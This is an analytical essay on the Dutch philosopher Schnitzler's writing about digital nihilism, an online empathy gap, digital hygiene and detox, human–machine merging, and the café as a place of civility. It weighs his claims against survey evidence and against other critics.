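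The media theorist Geert Lovink of the Hogeschool van Amsterdam draws a different lesson from people's failure to leave. De Volkskrant (2022) reported that people are stuck with their apps because these are easy to use and addictive, but also because their friends are on them. Lovink said, with regret, that he no longer believes consumers can bring about large changes. If he is right, many people could change their mentality with little effect, since each would still be waiting for the others to leave.

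### Testing a shared mentality

Schnitzler supports his claim about mentality with Nietzsche, Coebergh and his own observations of the habits of the time. But Coebergh is one lecturer in public relations and cannot represent a population, and the fact that most people use a product is poor evidence of why they use it.

The foreword to a publication by the Rathenau Instituut (2026), which advises the Dutch parliament on technology, illustrates the difficulty. A mother describes how her daughter and her friends can always see each other's location on Snapchat. This was handy for meeting in town but unpleasant after a break-up, when the girl and her former boyfriend could each see whom the other was with. The mother asked whether it would be nicer not to know. The daughter replied that you simply don't switch off your location for friends.

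Schnitzler's reading is that the girl has absorbed a culture that prizes control and being seen. Lovink's is that she puts up with it to stay in the group, and might happily switch it off if everyone else did. A survey could test the two readings by asking her and a few thousand others whether they would stop sharing if they had to do it alone, and then whether they would like the whole class to stop at once. If many people said no to the first question and yes to the second, that would be evidence for Lovink's view that they are trapped, and against Schnitzler's view that they want what the culture prizes.

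The part about God can be tested too. If the loss of religious purpose prepared people for the smartphone, believers should have been slower to adopt it. Some strictly Reformed Protestants in the Netherlands fit this pattern, since they kept television out of the house and now use filtered internet. But Brazil and Indonesia are far more religious than the Netherlands, and their people are among the world's most enthusiastic users of social media. Schnitzler could say that faith there is hollower than it looks, but that would make his claim hard to disprove.

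Even within one country, the mentality may not be so widely shared. Venekamp (2025), in *Digitale vooruitgang, maatschappelijke achteruitgang?*, a master's thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam, starts from the observation that Dutch people differ in their attitudes to embracing digital technology, and looks for the sources of the negative ones. Someone who resents having to arrange everything online, but does so because the town hall counter has closed, is not a last man. None of this would refute the more modest claim that many people trade privacy for convenience and prefer not to think about it, and most of the book's advice requires only that claim.

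### Nolen Gertz's version

Schnitzler writes that critics of the internet have been too timid to discuss nihilism, which has left a blind spot in the debate. Two people working in the Netherlands had already published books on the subject. Nolen Gertz, introduced in LSE Business Review's *Nihilism and Technology* (2018) as an assistant professor of applied philosophy at the University of Twente, published a book of the same title in 2018, and Lovink's *Digitaler Nihilismus* came out in German a year later. Schnitzler was referring to popular criticism, so these books do not entirely refute his claim.

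Gertz's thesis is very close to Schnitzler's. According to Sullins's review of *Nihilism and Technology*, Gertz thinks that information technology has become people's main distraction from a loss of meaning, and that users are complicit because the apps feed their own nihilistic desires. But Gertz examines habits, while Schnitzler examines a type of person. Gertz takes five ways of coping that Nietzsche saw in the nineteenth century and finds a modern form of each. Self-hypnosis becomes binge-watching, mechanical activity becomes exercise directed by a Fitbit, and the herd instinct appears on Facebook. Gertz's account is easier to argue with than a portrait of the nerd, because a reader can accept the part about binge-watching and reject the part about exercise.

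Gertz hopes that passive nihilism will eventually become active, so that people begin to question whether they know what "better" means. Schnitzler's register of values has much the same aim. Sullins doubts that Gertz needed to stay so faithful to Nietzsche's idea of nihilism instead of developing one better suited to the present. This is his main criticism, and it also applies to Schnitzler, whose explanation to Montessori Magazine shows how much of the argument works without Nietzsche. Doubts about the whole subject are older. When Smit reviewed Goudsblom's *Nihilisme en cultuur*, he complained that almost everyone who wrote about nihilism was either a "philosophical word gymnast" or a progressive believer, and welcomed Goudsblom as an exception.

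### Reception

De Bezige Bij's page on *Wij nihilisten* for foreign buyers prints two press quotations, but neither is safe evidence of what reviewers thought of the book. The newspaper Trouw praises a pleasantly readable plea that builds on philosophical literature and on the experience of students who went through digital abstention. This is plainly about the 2017 book. De Volkskrant calls an unnamed essay "as strong as it is unsettling", which could apply to any of the three. On its page for the 2017 book, the publisher had put the older quotations under the heading "Press on previous work". The page for *Wij nihilisten* has no such heading, so it gives a misleading impression of how the press received the book.

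Duong, an admirer, introduced the essay by asking how a "digital charlatan" like Mark Zuckerberg could have fooled people so completely. The word "charlatan" implies deception, but Schnitzler's answer is that people got what they wanted.

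## Empathy, artificial intelligence and the café: his writing since We Nihilists

Schnitzler's (2022) column *Empathy in times of digitisation* moved from what people want for themselves, the subject of *Wij nihilisten*, to how they treat each other. It appeared in May 2022 in the eleventh issue of the trade magazine *Data, Cybersecurity & Privacy*, and the legal website IE-Forum posted the column's opening on 22 August. By then Schnitzler was a regular columnist for both the magazine and Follow the Money.

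He starts from Public Prosecutor's Office figures showing a sharp rise over the past year in cases of sedition, threats and public assault. He grants that the quarrels of the pandemic contributed, but he also blames a side effect of life online, an "almost unbridgeable empathy gap". Online contacts are light and easy to drop. He suspects that people who get used to them find messy face-to-face meetings harder to bear and become less tolerant of anyone who sees things differently. Tracking and profiling make this worse by creating filter bubbles, in which people mostly meet others who think as they do.

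### Prosecutors' figures and a school in New York

Schnitzler gives no numbers for the rise in prosecutions and no evidence that a loss of empathy caused any of it. A jump within one year fits his explanation poorly, because smartphones had been spreading for almost fifteen years. The lockdowns did push more of life onto screens, which supports his explanation, but they also brought a curfew, closed businesses and family rows about vaccination, and one year's figures cannot separate these effects. Prosecutions could also rise with digitalisation even if nobody had become less empathetic, because typed threats, unlike shouted ones, leave a dated record.

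As evidence of the gap, he refers to "more and more studies" but names only Sherry Turkle, a clinical psychologist and professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He cites a case from her book *Reclaiming Conversation*, in which a school in upstate New York consulted her because teachers had noticed problems in their pupils' friendships. The dean said that twelve-year-olds were excluding other children the way eight-year-olds would, and teachers reported that pupils did not make eye contact or respond to body language. Turkle attributes this to conversation through screens, which lacks the other person's face, posture and tone. She argues that children need these to learn what someone else feels.

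Teachers see the same age group every year, so they are well placed to notice a change. But Turkle heard about this school because it had a problem, and schools without one had no reason to call her. Her explanation is also about children who have yet to learn empathy. Most adults who threatened a politician in 2021 must have learned to read a face before the smartphone existed. To explain their behaviour, Schnitzler needs to claim instead that people can unlearn empathy, and a school cannot provide evidence for that.

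Survey evidence offers mixed support for his appeal to "more and more studies". The psychologist Sara Konrath and her colleagues reported in 2011 that American students' scores on empathy questionnaires had fallen since 1979, most steeply after 2000. When her group later extended the series to 2018, it found that young Americans' scores had been rising since about 2008, roughly when they were buying their first smartphones. This makes a general decline hard to assert, but it doesn't refute the teachers, because the questionnaires measure how empathetic people think they are.

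The filter bubble is the weakest part of the argument. A man who threatens a minister on social media has evidently seen her opinions, probably often. A more plausible explanation is that a feed designed to hold his attention shows him his opponents at their most irritating. That could also damage empathy, but seeing more opposing views online would then not repair it.

### Digital hygiene

Schnitzler's remedy is digital hygiene. In the column, he says people should use search engines and platforms that respect their privacy, and keep certain hours and rooms free of screens at home, at work and in education. He had already used the term in *Suffering under the yoke of technology*, a VU Magazine interview about the 2021 book, where he said people can practise it only once they realise that something inside them manipulates them, just as the companies do.

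These habits solve different problems. A private search engine limits what a company learns about its user, while a dinner without phones gives people an hour of face-to-face conversation, which Turkle's pupils supposedly lacked. The dinner does nothing about profiling, but it matters a good deal more if the worry is empathy.

The word "hygiene" also raises the question of who has to do the work. Washing your hands helps, but European cities got rid of cholera largely by building sewers and supplying clean water. Schnitzler does mention a public measure, which he calls a constitution for the digital age. The European Commission presented it early in 2022, and its central premise is that technology should serve people. He finds it encouraging but insufficient for anyone who wants to nurture their own empathy. "Constitution" overstates the text's status, because it was a draft declaration of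 principles with no binding force. Screen-free lessons are more like sewers, because pupils don't need willpower when every phone in the room is in a locker.

### Digitale detox, a reissue

*Digitale detox* (2023) is the sixth, revised edition of the 2017 detox book, though it looks like a new book in a list of titles. The publisher is De Bezige Bij, which Schnitzler thanks in the preface, *Voorwoord bij de zesde druk*, for producing it so quickly. He updated the text with recent developments such as TikTok and the experiences of later students. He also added practical tips, because he says an art of living has to deal with the "how" as well as the "what" and the "why".

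The preface returns to the technology companies after an essay mostly about their users. Schnitzler cites the Canadian writer Naomi Klein, who argued that technology companies were using the pandemic to bring about a "Screen New Deal", a future with as little physical contact as possible. He also cites Frances Haugen, who revealed in 2021 that Facebook had withheld research on how Instagram affected teenagers' self-image.

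He thinks his students have changed too. Before the pandemic, he sometimes had to persuade them that a detox was useful, but since then he has seen a new eagerness. After the detox, more of them than ever buy a "dumbphone", which can do little more than call and text. He gives no count, and by 2023 the module may have been attracting students who already wanted to get away from their phones. Still, buying another phone takes money and effort, so it is a better sign of lasting change than a good mood on the last evening. It would help to know how many still used the dumbphone a year later.

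### The human, the machine and the therapist

*De mens, de machine & de therapeut* (2024) is about what people hand over to machines. It was probably written as a text, since BookBeat's description addresses a reader. The bookseller De Slegte offers it as an e-book and an MP3 audiobook, but in one place calls it a "set", which might suggest a series of recordings. The lack of a paperback in De Slegte's list is weak evidence that it isn't a text, since the shop offers *Filosofie van de kroeg* only as an e-book. Neither company names the publisher.

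According to that description, human history is a process in which people and machines merge until people become cyborgs, half human and half machine, and that point is approaching fast. As people hand over more of their abilities, it becomes more urgent to ask what makes a human life dignified in an age of artificial intelligence, digitalisation and robotisation. Schnitzler looks for the answer in the past, because he thinks people can understand what they are only by finding out how they became that way. He invites the reader to join him in "technotherapy" and asks where the fascination with technology comes from and which fears and dreams life in cyberspace responds to. He also asks whether the difference between real and fake still means anything in a world of virtual reality and deepfakes, which are convincing fake images or recordings of people.

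If people have always merged with their tools, the latest step might be as harmless as spectacles. Plato's Socrates warned that writing would weaken the memory. He may have been right, but writing also made it possible to follow an argument over three hundred pages. So people who outsource an ability aren't necessarily worse off. It depends on which ability it is and what they can do instead. A woman with a hearing aid has let a machine into her body, but she can follow a conversation at a noisy table again, so by the standard of the empathy column she has gained. Describing people as merged with their tools gives no rule for distinguishing her case from a harmful one.

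Therapy has a similar limit. If Schnitzler shows that people are drawn to machines because they fear death, they might be less controlled by the next gadget, as a patient may be less controlled by a fear once she knows where it began. But the origin of a wish does not determine whether it is good. The fear of death, for example, also led people to develop vaccines.

The description's Dutch phrase for a dignified existence, *menswaardig bestaan*, is one politicians use when they argue about the minimum income. Schnitzler came close to that meaning in 2021, when he told VU Magazine that sending bankers to work in debt relief would make them ask what a humane existence is. The 2024 description ties the phrase to human abilities, though someone with unpaid bills might consider being able to pay the rent more important.

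### Artificial intelligence by name

Few of Schnitzler's documented statements name artificial intelligence, and those that do contain almost no judgement of it. In the August 2023 preface he mentions ChatGPT, which he calls a language bot, as one of the recent developments he worked into the new edition. The 2024 catalogue description mentions artificial intelligence as part of the setting for its question about dignity, but the wording may not be his own. Neither text includes a view on whether people could lose control of AI systems, how governments should regulate them or how engineers could make them safe. The latest title on De Slegte's list is from 2024, so these books don't show what he thinks of the much more capable systems that have appeared since.

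Schnitzler's earlier fears about technology do not show whether he thinks engineers have the machines themselves under control. In 2021 he was worried about people obeying "algorithmic oracles", but he was talking about things like step counters and sleep apps. That fear has continued, since the 2024 description includes the question of whether we are perhaps turning into robots ourselves. Someone can share it and still think that engineers have the machines well under control, or can worry a great deal about the machines without worrying about step counters.

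### What a small café offers

*Filosofie van de kroeg* (Philosophy of the Pub, 2024) is Schnitzler's most constructive book, because it starts from a place where he thinks people get along. BookBeat's summary contrasts the mostly carefree mood of the café with political polarisation and a habit of seeing enemies everywhere. Schnitzler goes on a philosophical pub crawl to find out whether the small café holds clues to a milder way of living together. He had planned to use the pub only as the setting for an opening chapter, until a fellow philosopher told him to base the whole book on it.

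From the age of about seventeen, Schnitzler wanted a place where he could feel sheltered in relative anonymity and leave whenever he liked without giving a reason. He now has three such cafés in Amsterdam, where people know his name, what he drinks and little else. They can make him feel welcome with far less information than a social media company stores about its users.

Schnitzler also gathers information in the café, by watching and eavesdropping, which he calls an inexhaustible source of social knowledge. He has even turned the results into a product. But unlike web users tracked by cookies, the other customers can see him and lower their voices.

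People may also be milder in a café because they expect to meet again, a cause the empathy column does not mention. A regular who insults another will have to sit with him again, so he has a reason to hold back even if he has no idea what the other man feels. If so, the café makes people civil without necessarily making them more empathetic, and online quarrels may be harsher because the participants do not expect to see each other again.

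Schnitzler anticipates the objection that he idealises the pub. The pub he has in mind is small, cosy and more or less "brown" (the Dutch term for an old pub with dark wood and stained walls), with a mixed clientele. He answers that an idealised picture can show where a society might want to go, just as a dystopian novel shows where it should not. He adds that such cafés still exist, though they have become scarcer. Both answers are fair, but the existence of such cafés does not show that they make anyone milder after they leave.

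He also concedes that the café has traditionally been a male stronghold, that many women have good reason to hesitate before going to one alone in the evening, and that minorities and queer people cannot count on having the same experience he does. This weakens his case more than he acknowledges. A woman alone at the bar may not be left in peace, which is the very thing he values in a café. If women like her and people who don't drink stay away, the public is less mixed than it appears to him, and the regulars are in a filter bubble of their own.

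He leaves aside the mechanisms that include some people and exclude others, because he did not want to write a critique of the system. For the same reason, he says little about why pubs close, although there is some evidence that the closures matter. In a 2021 British study, the political scientist Diane Bolet found that people in districts where community pubs had closed were more likely to support UKIP, a radical-right party. Pubs also close in areas that are getting poorer, so the closures may partly reflect other losses, though Bolet tried to account for that. It would be useful to know whether the same holds when a library or a football club's canteen closes, since more people can feel at home there. Schnitzler says the café is only one of the places where people can learn to live together.
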